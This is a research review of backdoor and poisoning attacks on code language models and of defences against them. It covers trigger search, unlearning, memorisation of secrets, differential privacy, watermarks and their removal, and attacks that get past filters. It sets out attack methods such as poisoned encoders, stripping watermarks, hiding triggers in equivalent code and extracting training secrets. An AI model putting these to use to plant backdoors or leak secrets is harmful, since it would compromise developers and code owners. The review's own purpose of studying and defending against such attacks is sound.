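In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) took image classifiers that existing methods had purified and tuned them again on a very small number of poisoned samples. The models quickly relearned the backdoor. The researchers attribute this to the purified models remaining too close to the backdoored ones.

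EliBadCode seems vulnerable to the same problem, because it changes only the last layer and leaves intact whatever the earlier layers learned about the trigger. A developer who adapts the model to a new task will often replace the last layer, which would discard the repair but keep the features that recognise the trigger. The new layer might not learn to use those features from entirely clean data, but with a few poisoned samples it could probably learn to do so faster than a model that had never had the backdoor. Sun and colleagues did not tune their repaired models again, so this remains a prediction.

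For language models, the evidence from 2025 and 2026 is indirect. AdLIRA changes deeper layers than EliBadCode, which may make its repair harder to undo. But Easley and Farquhar say that AdLIRA does not stop someone who can fine-tune the model afterwards, and that dangerous knowledge may remain even when the model can no longer express it. Dubiński and colleagues did no later training in their experiments with inoculation prompts, but they also saw unwanted behaviour return after it had almost disappeared from a standard test. Clean data slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor that Souly and colleagues studied, but it did little in the control experiment with EliBadCode.

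A direct test of whether a repair removes a backdoor would need few resources. Researchers could repair a backdoored code model, fine-tune it on clean data for another task, and measure again how often the attack succeeds. They could then train both this model and one that never had a backdoor on the same handful of poisoned samples, too few to plant a backdoor in a clean model. If only the repaired model started to misbehave, the repair had just hidden the backdoor.

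CodePurify and Semantic Consensus Decoding avoid this problem because they are not meant to remove anything from the model, but the operator has to keep them running while the model is in use. CodePurify's threshold also depends on how the model responds to clean code, so the operator should set it again after every model update. Neither method protects a copy of the weights that someone else downloads and runs without it.

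## Studies of data leakage, unauthorised training and model copying

A code model may print a password from a training file, or reproduce a function without the notice its licence requires, even if it has no backdoor. The owner of restricted code may want proof that somebody trained on it, and a developer may want proof that somebody copied their model. Defences against leakage aim to prevent the model from memorising individual files, but the usual proofs of ownership depend on it memorising something the owner inserted.

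### How researchers measure memorisation

Secrets reach training data because programmers leave them in their code. *Practical Secrets Extraction against Black-box LLMs* (2026) cites a 2019 study that found exposed credentials in more than 100,000 GitHub repositories, with thousands of new credentials leaking every day. Private code can also end up in training data if a coding platform or an agent records it and the operator reuses the records. A model learns to predict an API key (a password that one program uses to access another) the same way it learns ordinary code. A random key is hard to learn, but the model may memorise it if it appears in several repositories or next to something distinctive, such as the name of the service.

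An extraction test checks whether a model can reproduce a training sample. *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?* (2025) uses a common definition, in which a string s is extractable with k tokens of context if s directly follows some k-token string p in the training data and the model continues p with exactly s when it always picks the most likely next token. Researchers with the training data can run this test on thousands of samples, but an attacker usually has to guess p, for instance by typing the first lines of a standard configuration file. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) lists other approaches, such as generating code from an empty prompt and searching the training data for matches.

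To guess whether a sample was in the training set, a simple membership-inference test checks whether the model finds it unusually predictable, but a common sorting function is predictable to any code model. Counterfactual memorisation, which *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) defines for general language models, deals with this by comparing models that saw the sample with models that did not:

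mem(x) = average performance on x of models trained with x − average performance on x of models trained without x

This requires training many models, which is rarely affordable for large ones. A cheaper method is to plant canaries, invented secrets that cannot occur anywhere else. The researcher ranks all N possible values of the secret by how likely the model finds them, then computes

exposure = log₂ N − log₂ (rank of the true secret)

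For a six-digit code, the exposure is about 20 if the model ranks the true code first and 1 if it ranks the code in the middle. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) planted such codes, called canaries, in general language models and models that also read images. It warns that the results do not translate into leakage rates for real records. Failing to recover a canary doesn't prove that a model is safe either, since another prompt might work.

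### What code models memorise

Catal, Rani and Gall (2025), in *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation*, ran one of the more careful extraction tests on code models. They fine-tuned six models from the CodeLlama, CodeGen and DeepSeek-Coder families, with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters, on 25 Python repositories. The repositories were newer than the models, so they could not have been in the pretraining data. They then took 3,000 snippets of 100 tokens from the training data, gave each model the first 50 tokens of each snippet and generated five continuations.

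A snippet counted as an exact match if any of the model's five continuations was identical to the original, and as a fuzzy match if any had a CodeBLEU similarity above 0.85. Snippets that the model could already complete before fine-tuning did not count. Sampling more than once raises the measured leakage rate, because a snippet that the model reproduces 5% of the time has a 23% chance of appearing at least once in five attempts. Leakage rates from two studies are therefore comparable only if both sampled the models in the same way.

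Overall memorisation rates were low, but they are lower bounds because other prompts might extract more. Larger models memorised more. During fine-tuning, a model could memorise a snippet and later forget it, but the set of memorised snippets became more stable over time. Licence texts were by far the most memorised type of snippet. In the comparison across snippet types, frequent snippets had about three times the odds of being memorised, and repetitive snippets were also easier to memorise. Control-flow code, such as conditions and loops, was mostly reproduced in fuzzy form. A company might worry most about this type because it can contain business rules.

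The study did not count passwords or keys separately. Its results for licences and import statements may not apply to a random key, which is neither frequent nor repetitive.

### Removing secrets and duplicates before training

The most direct defence is to delete secrets from the training data. Software can search for known key formats, but names and home-made passwords have no fixed format. *DeCoMa* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) mentions that StarCoder's developers employed thousands of annotators to help remove personal information from its training data.

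Deduplication reduces the number of times each remaining secret appears in the training data. Exact deduplication removes extra copies of identical files. Near-deduplication also finds files that differ slightly, typically by computing a short signature for each file and comparing files with similar signatures.

Catal and colleagues applied both forms of deduplication before fine-tuning their models, but the models still memorised some of the data. A licence header, a block of imports or a password that a company reuses across projects can recur in hundreds of otherwise different files, so a developer should also look for repeated passages within files.

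### Differentially private training

Differential privacy limits how much any one training sample can affect the finished model. Let A be a training procedure that involves some randomness. It is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two data sets D and D′ that differ in one sample, and any set S of possible models,

P(A(D) ∈ S) ≤ exp(ε) · P(A(D′) ∈ S) + δ

A small ε means the model would probably have turned out much the same without the sample, so an attacker can learn little about that sample. Apart from the small allowance δ, including a sample can make an outcome at most 1.1 times as likely for ε = 0.1 and 2.7 times as likely for ε = 1. For ε = 10, the factor is about 22,000, which is almost no guarantee.

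The usual training method is DP-SGD. In each step, the software picks a random batch and computes the gradient gᵢ (the change to the weights that would reduce the error) separately for each sample. It scales down any gradient longer than a limit C, adds random noise and averages over the batch size B:

g = (1/B) · [Σ gᵢ · min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + noise]

The noise has a standard deviation of σC for each weight, where the developer chooses σ. A separate calculation adds up the privacy lost over all steps to give the final ε.

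Catal and colleagues retrained each of their six models with ε at 0.1, 1 and 10. Even at ε = 10, memorisation fell by about 70% for licences and nearly 100% for import statements, but only about 20% for control-flow code. The licence figure is imprecise because the benchmark contained only about 21 licence snippets. Lower values of ε reduced memorisation slightly further, but not significantly.

The method worked best on text that recurs in many files, which is surprising because differential privacy limits the influence of each sample but not of what the samples have in common. Perhaps the noise in training made the models learn less about the data in general. Their perplexity on held-out code from the same repositories was significantly higher at ε = 0.1 and 1, which supports this explanation.

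The measured loss of programming ability was small, and the team found no significant change in the share of problems solved, either on HumanEval or on 45 problems drawn from the fine-tuning data. But with only six models, their test can reach significance only if all six change in the same direction, so five could have become worse without a significant result. HumanEval also measures skills that the models mostly had before fine-tuning. Training time and energy use rose, but not significantly.

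The formal guarantee is weaker for a secret that appears in more than one training sample. If a password occurs in five samples, an ε of 1 per sample becomes 5 for the password, and the factor e^ε rises from 2.7 to about 148. The team also set δ to one divided by the number of samples. This is high, since a procedure that published one random sample in full would meet the same limit.

Results on general language models are less favourable. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) found that differential privacy sometimes reduced leakage more than other defences, but was unstable and could harm performance. *TRAP* (2026), also on general models, rates each defence by the worst of four memorisation scores. This is stricter than the single extraction test in the code study, and useful because an attacker can choose whichever method works best.

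### Unlearning and output filtering

A developer who discovers a secret in a finished model can retrain it without the files that contain the secret, which is expensive, or try to make it unlearn the secret. Unlearning private data is harder to verify than unlearning a trigger, because the model may still output the secret in response to a prompt that nobody tested.

*Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* compared two such methods with differential privacy. Direct preference optimisation trains a model to prefer one answer over another, in this case the one without the private information. UnDIAL lowers the model's scores for the memorised tokens and trains it to match the lowered scores. Both offered a steadier balance between privacy and performance than differential privacy, but left considerable room for improvement. The comparison used general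 language models and did not test whether a code model could meet its own requirement, which is to forget the value of a key but still be able to write a configuration file.

Output filters block answers that contain known secrets or long passages from the training data, without changing the model. An exact-match filter would miss the fuzzy copies that Catal and colleagues found, in which the model may have changed variable names or formatting, but a looser filter would block more legitimate code. Like input checks, output filters do not protect published weights.

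### Watermarks that reveal unauthorised training

Membership inference is weak evidence in a dispute over ordinary code, since a model may predict a function well without having seen it. A dataset watermark gives the owner something more distinctive to look for. Before releasing the data, the owner changes some samples to pair a trigger in the code with an unusual target. A model trained on the data should then produce the target more often when the trigger is present.

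CoProtector (2022) uses conspicuous markers, such as the variable names "poisoning" and "protection", or pairs of statements that do nothing useful. CodeMark (2023) uses choices between equivalent ways of writing code. In Python, for example, `[]` and `list()` both create an empty list, and `range(n)` is equivalent to `range(0, n)`. CodeMark rewrites samples so that `list()` and `range(0, n)` appear together unusually often. The programs still work, and a reader is unlikely to notice the changes.

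The owner needs only a suspected model's outputs to test it. The owner gives the model some prompts with the trigger and some without, counts how often the target appears in each case, and calculates how likely a difference at least that large would be by chance. Researchers usually accept a probability (p-value) below 0.05 as proof. This is too lenient for an accusation, because an owner who tests 20 innocent models can expect about one false match. But successful watermarks often give p-values below 10⁻²⁰, so the owner could use a much stricter limit.

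### Removing a dataset watermark

Xiao and colleagues developed DeCoMa to show how a thief could remove the watermark from a data set. It reduces code to general patterns, for example by replacing specific names with placeholders, and counts how often each pair of patterns occurs together. It flags a pair whose count is more than three standard deviations above the average for both of its patterns. Some pairs are common in any code, such as "numpy" and "np" in Python, so DeCoMa ignores those that also stand out in a small clean data set. It then deletes every sample that contains a remaining flagged pair.

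In the main tests, DeCoMa found all the samples watermarked by CoProtector and CodeMark. Watermark tests did not flag CodeT5 models trained on the remaining data, because the p-values were above 0.05 or the models' output contained no watermark. DeCoMa also deleted about 37% of the clean samples, but this hardly affected the models' performance. It took less than an hour per data set, compared with over 20 hours for spectral signatures and activation clustering. Spectral signatures, activation clustering and CodeDetector all flagged watermarked code completion samples about as rarely as clean ones.

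KillBadCode appears to do better. *PuzzleMark* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that it flagged about 60% of CodeMark's samples, but it also flagged most of the same samples before they were watermarked. CodeMark can only use code that contains certain constructions, and such code tends to be long and complex, which makes it look suspicious even without a watermark.

A thief can also remove a watermark by having a language model rewrite the code. Xiao and colleagues tested this on 50 samples per watermark. GPT-4 removed the watermark in 90–100% of samples and CodeLlama in 42–96%. They considered the method impractical for a whole data set because each sample took about 36 seconds. At that rate, 450,000 samples would take 4,500 hours, but a thief who processed 100 at once would need less than two days. Developers might also remove watermarks by accident. Qwen's developers used a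 model to rewrite web pages for its training data, and rewriting code in the same way could destroy a watermark.

PuzzleMark is designed to avoid DeCoMa's frequency analysis by not repeating the same pair. It combines two variable names from each sample into a third. For example, a function that contains `key` and `iterator` gets a variable called `key_iterator`. A model trained on this data learns to combine names, and the owner can test for this with a name the model has never seen. Huang and colleagues trained three models of 1 to 3 billion parameters on the watermarked data, and the test gave p-values below 10⁻¹⁴⁰ for all three. None of the 18 tests on models without a watermark gave a false match. Watermarking hardly changed performance.

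Four detection methods found at most 30% of PuzzleMark's samples on average. One detector could have done much better than the rest, but the watermark also remained verifiable after attempts to remove it and to dilute it with other data. The attackers in these tests did not know how the watermark worked, and one who did could simply rename all the variables. The teams behind DeCoMa and PuzzleMark overlap, so an independent test would be valuable.

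### Watermarks that reveal a copied model

A developer can protect a model in a similar way, by training it to give an unusual answer to a secret trigger. If a suspected copy gives the same answer, that is evidence it came from the original. *Towards Generalized and Stealthy Watermarking for Generative Code Models* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces one such method, CodeGuard, and tests it on CodeT5. CodeGuard takes the words the model pays most attention to and replaces letters in them with lookalikes from other alphabets, such as a Cyrillic "а" for a Latin "a".

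They compared CodeGuard with CoProtector, CodeMark and ModMark, which hides its trigger in the tokenizer. The table shows how often the watermark appeared in response to its trigger. The developer had watermarked 10% of the training samples, except with ModMark, which doesn't use watermarked samples. The two figures in each cell are for the CodeXGLUE and CodeSearchNet data sets, with ranges for two versions of ModMark.

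| Watermark | Code summarisation | Code generation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CodeGuard | 100%, 98% | 100%, 100% |
| CoProtector | 80%, 88% | 94%, 95% |
| CodeMark | 36%, 41% | 0.5%, 0.6% |
| ModMark | 100%, 100% | 33–67%, 38–68% |

CodeMark's poor result is partly due to the tasks tested. It was designed for code completion, where both the trigger and the target are code, and it worked well on that task in the DeCoMa experiments. For code generation, Li and colleagues had to put a fixed word in the natural-language request instead.

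CodeGuard did not reduce clean performance. On CodeXGLUE, the BLEU score for summaries was 0.798 with the watermark and 0.791 without it. CodeMark lowered the CodeBLEU score for generated code from 0.729 to 0.645, though some of this drop may have occurred only because its equivalent rewrites no longer match the reference text.

The CodeGuard paper tests only whether existing filters detect the method and leaves deliberate removal to future work, so how well the method survives removal is unknown. It is probably fragile. A script that looks for foreign letters inside English words would find the altered training samples, and the operator of a stolen model could convert such letters in every request so that the trigger never reaches the model.

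A secret trigger also offers little protection against a rival who trains a new model on the original's answers. The rival's questions would not normally contain the trigger, so the new model would not learn to react to it. Output watermarks may be more useful here because they mark the generated code itself. SrcMarker hides an identification number in the choice of names and equivalent constructions. SWEET slightly favours certain tokens, but only where several are plausible, since changing a token that the syntax requires would break the program. However, output watermarks are mainly meant to identify generated code, and they do not have to survive the training of another model to do that.

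### Watermarks as deliberate backdoors

These trigger-based watermarks work like backdoors, by training the model to react to a hidden pattern. The survey by Yang and colleagues therefore lists dataset watermarks under "poisoning for good". A watermark differs from a backdoor attack in who plants the pattern and how the model responds to it.

Xiao and colleagues treated two backdoor attacks, BadCode and AFRAIDOOR, as watermarks and found that both left a clear signal in the trained model, with p-values below 10⁻³⁰. DeCoMa removed both backdoors as thoroughly as it removed CodeMark. A filter that detects only the hidden association can't distinguish an owner's mark from an attacker's, so a developer who removes backdoors this way may also remove watermarks.

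Some owners also try to damage models trained on their code without permission. CoProtector includes ways of altering code that make a model trained on it perform worse. *DuCodeMark* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a watermarking method that does this only if somebody removes the watermark. The method selects functions with a rare return type and watermarks about half of them. It alters the other half, which in the code-completion version always return the same wrong value. A model trained on both halves does not learn the wrong value, but if a thief deletes the watermarked half, the model learns it because every remaining function of that type returns it.

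The share of tasks that the models solved at the first attempt fell by only 0.6% with the watermark in place, but by 28.6% after its removal. This may deter thieves, but a licensed user who filters the data for ordinary reasons could remove the same samples without knowing that they were watermarked. The resulting model would write faulty code, harming programmers who rely on it but had no part in the dispute.

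## Studies that compare defences from different stages

Most experiments so far tested one new defence against attacks that its inventors had picked, which makes results from different stages hard to compare. *Securing Code Understanding* (June 2026) allows a more direct comparison. A team from Nanjing University and three other universities ran five defences, covering all three stages, on the same models, tasks and triggers. However, the triggers belonged to natural backdoors, and the inventors of the five defences had designed them for planted backdoors.

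### Backdoors that nobody planted

The team used EliBadCode to search for triggers in models trained normally on clean data, as if somebody had tampered with them. A trigger is a variable or function name that pushes the model towards a chosen answer when it replaces the original name. In defect detection, the team tried to force each of the two labels. In code search, it tried to move a snippet up the results for queries containing "file" or "data". In summarisation, it tried to swap "open" with "close" and "read" with "write", and in code repair, "true" with "false" and "==" with "!=".

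That makes 12 targets, which the team tried on fine-tuned versions of CodeBERT, CodeT5 and UniXcoder. It also tried the four summarisation targets on StarCoder-1B and DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B without fine-tuning, which brought the total to 44 scenarios. A sixth model, GPT-3.5, appears only in a later test. The table shows how often the best trigger worked, except for code search, where it instead gives the average rank of snippets initially ranked at about the 50% mark.

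| Target | CodeBERT | CodeT5 | UniXcoder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defect detection, defective code labelled safe | 57% | 10% | 74% |
| Defect detection, safe code labelled defective | 18% | 3% | 62% |
| Code search, rank | Top 24–31% | Top 25–32% | Top 26–27% |
| Summarisation | 1–10% | 7–22% | 1–5% |
| Code repair | 2–9% | 1–6% | 1–4% |

In summarisation, StarCoder and DeepSeek-Coder gave similar results to the smaller models, with success rates of 3% to 10%. The team concludes that natural backdoors are prevalent. However, this kind of search always returns its best candidate, and the team set no minimum success rate for a backdoor. A name that changes 1% of summaries is hardly a backdoor. The evidence for natural backdoors is much stronger in defect detection, where it was easier in all three models to hide a defect than to cause a false alarm. Natural triggers were still weaker there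 than planted ones, which succeeded nearly 100% of the time on the same kinds of detector.

Some of the triggers look more like adversarial examples that happen to work on many inputs. One that hides defects from CodeBERT is a clumsy name made of five words, one of which never occurs in the data set and another in only two samples, so the model can't have learned to associate the whole name with safe code. Other triggers are ordinary names. Renaming the variable `path` to `filename` moved a snippet with a hard-coded secret from sixth to second place for the query "Read credentials from file". The word `filename` occurs in 9,218 samples of the code-search data, so a programmer could easily use this trigger by accident.

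Natural triggers also change the model's internal representations less than planted ones do. In a backdoored CodeBERT, a planted trigger moved the representation of a function by about 1 in the seventh layer and 7.8 in the twelfth and last. A natural trigger in a clean model moved it by only 2.8 in the last layer. Inputs with the natural trigger stayed mixed in with normal ones, so a method that looks for a separate cluster would probably miss them.

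### Where natural triggers come from

The team suspected bias in the training data. For each token t in the code, they computed xₜ, the share of its occurrences that fall under the target label, and then

z = (xₜ − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of these shares over the whole vocabulary. They counted a token as biased if z was above 3. In CodeBERT, every trigger they examined for code search and summarisation contained at least one biased token. One of them, for example, was a five-part name ending in `filename`, which had a z-score of 6.5. When the team deleted that part, the average rank of the triggered snippets slipped from the top 31% to 41%. Deleting an unbiased part usually changed little.

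Bias alone doesn't explain why the triggers work, though. In code search, the five most biased tokens on their own worked only slightly better than five random ones, so the trigger search must have found combinations that add to the effect of bias.

The team then varied seven training settings one at a time, including batch size, learning rate and number of epochs. The success rate of the triggers stayed at around 40%. Batch size had greatly affected planted poison in the experiments by Wang and colleagues, where each model had only a few poisoned samples to learn from. A biased word may appear in thousands of samples, which probably makes its effect much harder to dilute.

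This test used defect detection, whereas the analysis of bias used code search and summarisation, so the team did not compare the two possible causes on the same task. The team describes dataset bias as the primary cause in the paper's conclusion, but as one possible cause in the results section. The latter description fits the evidence better.

Natural triggers can also work on models other than the one where the team found them. They transferred best between different models fine-tuned on the same data, and less well between two versions of the same model, one fine-tuned on Python and the other on Java. Because GPT-3.5's weights are private, the team trained a 350-million-parameter model on its summaries of Java methods and searched that model for triggers instead. The team found triggers for three of the four targets, and one of the three worked on GPT-3.5, with a 12% success rate.

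This attack is weak against GPT-3.5, but its transfer between models with shared data matters to defenders. A developer who replaces a vulnerable model and fine-tunes the new one on the same public data set may get the same weakness again.

### Five defences on the same triggers

The team tested five defences on only the three smaller models. Activation clustering and KillBadCode filter the training data, DeCE changes the loss function, CodePurify cleans inputs, and the unlearning step of EliBadCode repairs the finished model. The table shows the attack success rate in percent, except for code search, where it shows the triggered snippet's rank and a higher number is better for the defender.

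| Task and model | No defence | Activation clustering | KillBadCode | DeCE | CodePurify | Unlearning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defect detection, CodeBERT | 37.7 | 23.6 | 43.6 | 47.1 | 15.4 | 1.9 |
| Defect detection, CodeT5 | 6.4 | 11.9 | 4.3 | 11.6 | 4.6 | 5.7 |
| Defect detection, UniXcoder | 68.1 | 28.7 | 62.5 | 68.4 | 29.1 | 1.2 |
| Code search, CodeBERT (rank) | 27.2 | 34.3 | 33.6 | 35.7 | 37.1 | 49.3 |
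| Code search, CodeT5 (rank) | 28.1 | 30.8 | 33.2 | 32.8 | 33.0 | 46.9 |
| Code search, UniXcoder (rank) | 26.5 | 32.2 | 34.2 | 35.4 | 38.2 | 49.9 |
| Summarisation, CodeBERT | 8.3 | 12.6 | 9.0 | 7.4 | 6.2 | 2.2 |
| Summarisation, CodeT5 | 16.0 | 17.2 | 9.4 | 18.3 | 8.4 | 6.3 |
| Summarisation, UniXcoder | 3.0 | 5.4 | 7.8 | 6.7 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| Code repair, CodeBERT | 5.9 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 3.3 | 2.8 | 2.7 |
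| Code repair, CodeT5 | 3.1 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Code repair, UniXcoder | 2.3 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 3.9 | 2.0 | 0.7 |

Unlearning was by far the most effective of the five defences. It cut the average attack success rate to 3.0% in defect detection, 3.5% in summarisation and 1.7% in repair, and in code search it moved the snippets back near the middle of the ranking. It also reduced code search performance the most. Mean reciprocal rank, a measure of how near the top the right answer appears, fell by 2.5 to 4.6 points, compared with at most one point for the other four defences.

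In its original tests, DeCE cut the success of planted backdoors to almost nothing. In this study, it raised the attack success rate in six of the nine table rows that report it, including from 37.7% to 47.1% for CodeBERT in defect detection. This fits the suspicion that a model learns a common bias too early for DeCE to suppress it.

The data filters have a similar difficulty, since no sample is poisoned. KillBadCode removes samples with tokens that look out of place, but `filename` looks normal. CodePurify checks whether a single element dominates the answer, regardless of why, and it more than halved the rate for CodeBERT and UniXcoder in defect detection.

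Smaller differences in the table are hard to interpret. Activation clustering, KillBadCode and DeCE all require training a new model, and the team attacked the new models with triggers made for the old ones. The transfer tests showed that such triggers may work less well simply because the model has changed. In code search, all three defences moved the snippets down by a similar amount, but without a control model retrained with no defence, it is unclear how much of that change the defences caused. For CodeBERT in defect detection, the test of seven training settings is a rough control. The rate stayed near 40% across those settings, so activation clustering's 23.6% probably reflects a real effect.

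The summarisation figures are also inconsistent. CodeBERT's starting rate is 8.3% in this comparison, but the team's earlier results for the same four targets average 5.8%. A change of two or three points in that task therefore means little.

The good result for unlearning needs the most caution, because the same search supplied the triggers for both the unlearning and the test. The team acknowledges this but replies that unlearning also beat defences unrelated to trigger search. However, any defence that has the test triggers in advance has an advantage over those that do not. Several team members also helped develop EliBadCode, although several also helped develop KillBadCode, which did badly. The comparison is evidence that unlearning can remove a trigger the defender has found.

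Each defence column describes one defence used alone. The team did not combine any of them.

### Triggers that the search misses

EliBadCode keeps refining a single trigger, so the candidates it produces tend to be close variants. The team therefore developed ScanNBT, which searches in rounds. Each round starts with a random name and improves it until the success rate has not risen for ten steps in a row. ScanNBT then records the best version, bans its tokens from all later rounds, and starts again with another random name.

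The team measured the variety of the triggers by dividing the number of different tokens in them by the total number. When the target was for CodeBERT to label defective code safe, this share was 0.93 for ScanNBT and 0.21 for EliBadCode. A large difference was almost inevitable because ScanNBT bans tokens it has already used. The more informative result is that the additional triggers still worked, with an average success rate in defect detection of 22.0%, compared with 20.9% for EliBadCode's. The search took about as long as EliBadCode's, from 15 minutes per target in defect detection to almost six hours in code repair.

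So a clean model can have many unrelated natural triggers, and unlearning targets only those that somebody has found. The team warns that an attacker who finds another one could succeed almost as often as before the repair. It did not test this, although it could have unlearned EliBadCode's triggers and then attacked the repaired model with ScanNBT's. If several triggers depend on the same biased word, unlearning one may weaken the rest, so the attack might have succeeded less often than the team warns.

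ScanNBT looks only for triggers in names, because its gradient-based search can swap one token for another but can't rearrange a loop and keep the program valid. It may therefore miss natural triggers in indentation and control flow. The team suggests searching graphs of the program's structure for these.

A more thorough search would also produce more false alarms. The C function `strcpy` often causes memory errors, so a defect detector should react to it, and a developer who unlearned every influential name would damage the detector. The team does not count features like `strcpy` as natural backdoors but admits that the boundary is unclear, since a model can rely too heavily on a good clue.

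### Attacks that pass a defence at one stage

Research on attacks shows other gaps in relying on a single defence. Many developers start from a public encoder, such as CodeBERT, and fine-tune it on their own data. *Training on Clean Data but Getting Backdoored Models!*, from the 2026 software-engineering conference ICSE, describes an attacker who tampers with the encoder before publishing it. Users who fine-tune it on clean data still get a backdoored model. Across three encoders and three tasks, the average attack success rate reached 91.62%, while normal performance fell by 1.26%.

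In this case, the user's data contains nothing for a filter to detect. The researchers also report that popular defences failed to warn the user when a trigger appeared in the model's input.

Other attackers do poison the training data but leave no odd token in it. In *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models*, the trigger is a rare way of writing ordinary code, such as a `while` loop where most programmers would write a `for` loop. With 5% of the data poisoned, the attack often succeeded more than 93% of the time and reduced normal performance by less than 1%. On average, detectors caught over 25% less of this poison than of poison with inserted triggers.

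The obvious countermeasure is to rewrite all code in one uniform style. When the researchers had a language model do this, it disrupted about 63% of these triggers and over 97% of the inserted ones. Fixed rewriting rules can work, but the researchers consider them impractical. If a developer used the language model to clean a fine-tuning set and the same rate applied, over a third of the poisoned samples would still work. That could be enough for a backdoor, since Wang and colleagues needed only a handful of samples to plant one.

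KillBadCode's 100% recall in its inventors' tests also depended on the triggers they chose. In *Transferable Backdoor Attacks for Code Models via Sharpness-Aware Adversarial Perturbation*, Chang, Huang and colleagues (2026) renamed identifiers differently in every sample to suit the surrounding code. They also made the attack more realistic by preparing the poison on one public data set and training the victims, the small models PLBART and CodeT5, on another, again at a 5% poisoning rate.

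On CodeT5, KillBadCode found practically every poisoned sample with dead code, and those attacks failed completely after filtering. But it found only 18% to 24% of the poisoned samples with adapted names, and filtering lowered that attack's average success rate from 80.1% to just 73.2%. Even against dead code, the filter was less precise than in the tests by Sun and colleagues. Judging by its F1 scores of 35% to 45%, it also discarded between 13% and 20% of the clean samples.

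Static analysis can also fail because the poisoned samples never contain the full insecure line. Rubel, Noppel and Wressnegger (2025), in *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions*, used such samples to poison code-completion models. The model learns to assemble the line from the context, so a scanner that looks for the line finds no match in the training data.

The attack did not work reliably. With 2% of the data poisoned, one variant made CodeGen models suggest a particular function that can expose private files. The function appeared in 66% of completions at 350 million parameters, 37% at 2 billion and 67% at 6 billion. The same variant was also meant to make the models write code vulnerable to SQL injection, but it almost never did. Still, Rubel and colleagues found that most defences, except fine-pruning, offered little protection. Fine-pruning is applied after training. It removes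 neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs, then fine-tunes the remaining network.

An attacker can also tamper with users' prompts without changing the data or the weights. Chua, Nambiar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AKRASIA* on six reasoning models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The attack kept an average success rate of up to 98.82% in 14 of the 18 tests with a defence in place. The attacker needs access to the user's prompt, which is a demanding condition, but doesn't have to get past any data filter or scan of the weights. The researchers also report that people often missed the attack, although only two developers took part in that check.

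### How well such studies test a defence

Code models are not unusual in lacking tests of combined defences. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences, nearly all from nine leading conferences on security and AI. Almost 60% of the defences act after training and 33% during it. Before-training defences and hybrids of several stages are rare, at under 5%, and only one paper (less than 1%) covers all stages.

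Only 58% of the papers consider an adaptive attacker, and about 5% report how long the defence takes to run. Over 73% use MNIST or CIFAR-10, two data sets of tiny, easy-to-classify images. The five attacks that researchers test most often all date from 2021 or earlier.

Abad and colleagues then ran 15 of the defences themselves, in more than 3,000 experiments on image classifiers. Results from one data set often did not hold on another. Metasift, a before-training defence, was the only one that worked on ImageNet-1K, a set of over a million photographs. It kept the attack success rate at or below 1% and the accuracy between 66% and 80%. On the smaller CIFAR-100, accuracy with Metasift was about 12%. When they repeated one experiment ten times, clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but the attack success rate varied a lot for more than half of them.

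They used the default settings of every defence and admit that this probably made several look worse than they are. Their experiments also provide no direct evidence about code. But the problems they describe are easy to recognise in the studies above.

*Securing Code Understanding* gives one figure per defence, model and task, with no range over repeated runs. If attack success rates vary as much for code models as for image classifiers, chance alone might account for a good part of DeCE's rise from 37.7% to 47.1%. The pattern across several rows is better evidence that DeCE doesn't help than any single figure. A strength of the study is that its models had never been attacked, so it shows what the five defences do to a clean model. Abad and colleagues found that most papers leave this out. In this study, the defences usually did little damage.

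Researchers who introduce an attack have the opposite bias from those who introduce a defence. They want the defence to fail and have little reason to tune it. They can adjust the attack until it gets past the existing defences, while the defender in the experiment can't respond. Chang and colleagues, for instance, measured their attack's success after only one defence, KillBadCode, and tried no method that repairs the trained model. They note that EliBadCode does not cover generation tasks like theirs. The high success rates show that the defence can fail, but not how often it would fail against attackers who had never studied it.

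Apart from GPT-3.5 and the six models in *AKRASIA*, every model in these comparisons has 6 billion parameters or fewer, and most have far fewer. CodeBERT and CodeT5 are standard test models for code, much as MNIST and CIFAR-10 are standard datasets for images. Using them makes studies easier to compare, but a defence that works on them may not work on a current coding agent.

### What failed defences imply for combinations

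None of these studies measured whether a second defence stops the attacks that the first one misses, so their results don't support the 2024 proposal.

Some attacks are difficult for defences at more than one stage. A poisoned encoder gets past both the user's data filter and the input checks that the researchers tried, so using both would not stop it. Triggers that differ from sample to sample seem to cause a similar problem. Chang and colleagues also tested AFRAIDOOR, an attack that uses such triggers, and KillBadCode found less than 30% of its samples. AFRAIDOOR had also survived EliBadCode's repair better than the other two attacks in defect and clone detection, so the two defences may well miss some of the same triggers.

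In other cases, one later defence may be enough. Fine-pruning helped against poison that static analysis could not find, and unlearning beat four alternatives on natural backdoors. If those results hold up, adding a data filter would be worthwhile only if it lowered the attack success rate further, by enough to justify the clean samples it discards.

A developer also can't work out the effect of combining defences from their separate results. In defect detection, activation clustering left CodeBERT with an attack success rate of 23.6%, and CodePurify left it with 15.4%. Together they might reduce the rate to almost zero, if CodePurify caught nearly all the triggered inputs that still fool the retrained model, or they might leave it at 15% or more. CodePurify relies on the model's confidence, and its 15.4% comes from the original CodeBERT, but in a combination it would have to use a model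 trained on the filtered data. An experimenter would need to train that model, run CodePurify on its inputs and measure the success rate again. This would also require a new search for triggers, because the old ones came from a model that the developer no longer uses.

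## Theory of combining defences and the conflicts it predicts

A common way to estimate the effect of a combination is to multiply the failure rates of its parts. Suppose three defences miss 20%, 30% and 40% of attacks. If they fail independently of one another, the share of attacks that gets past all three is

0.20 × 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.024

or 2.4%, about an eighth of what the best defence misses on its own. But if every attack that the best defence misses also gets past the other two, 20% get through and the other two add nothing. The separate miss rates don't tell a developer which of these to expect.

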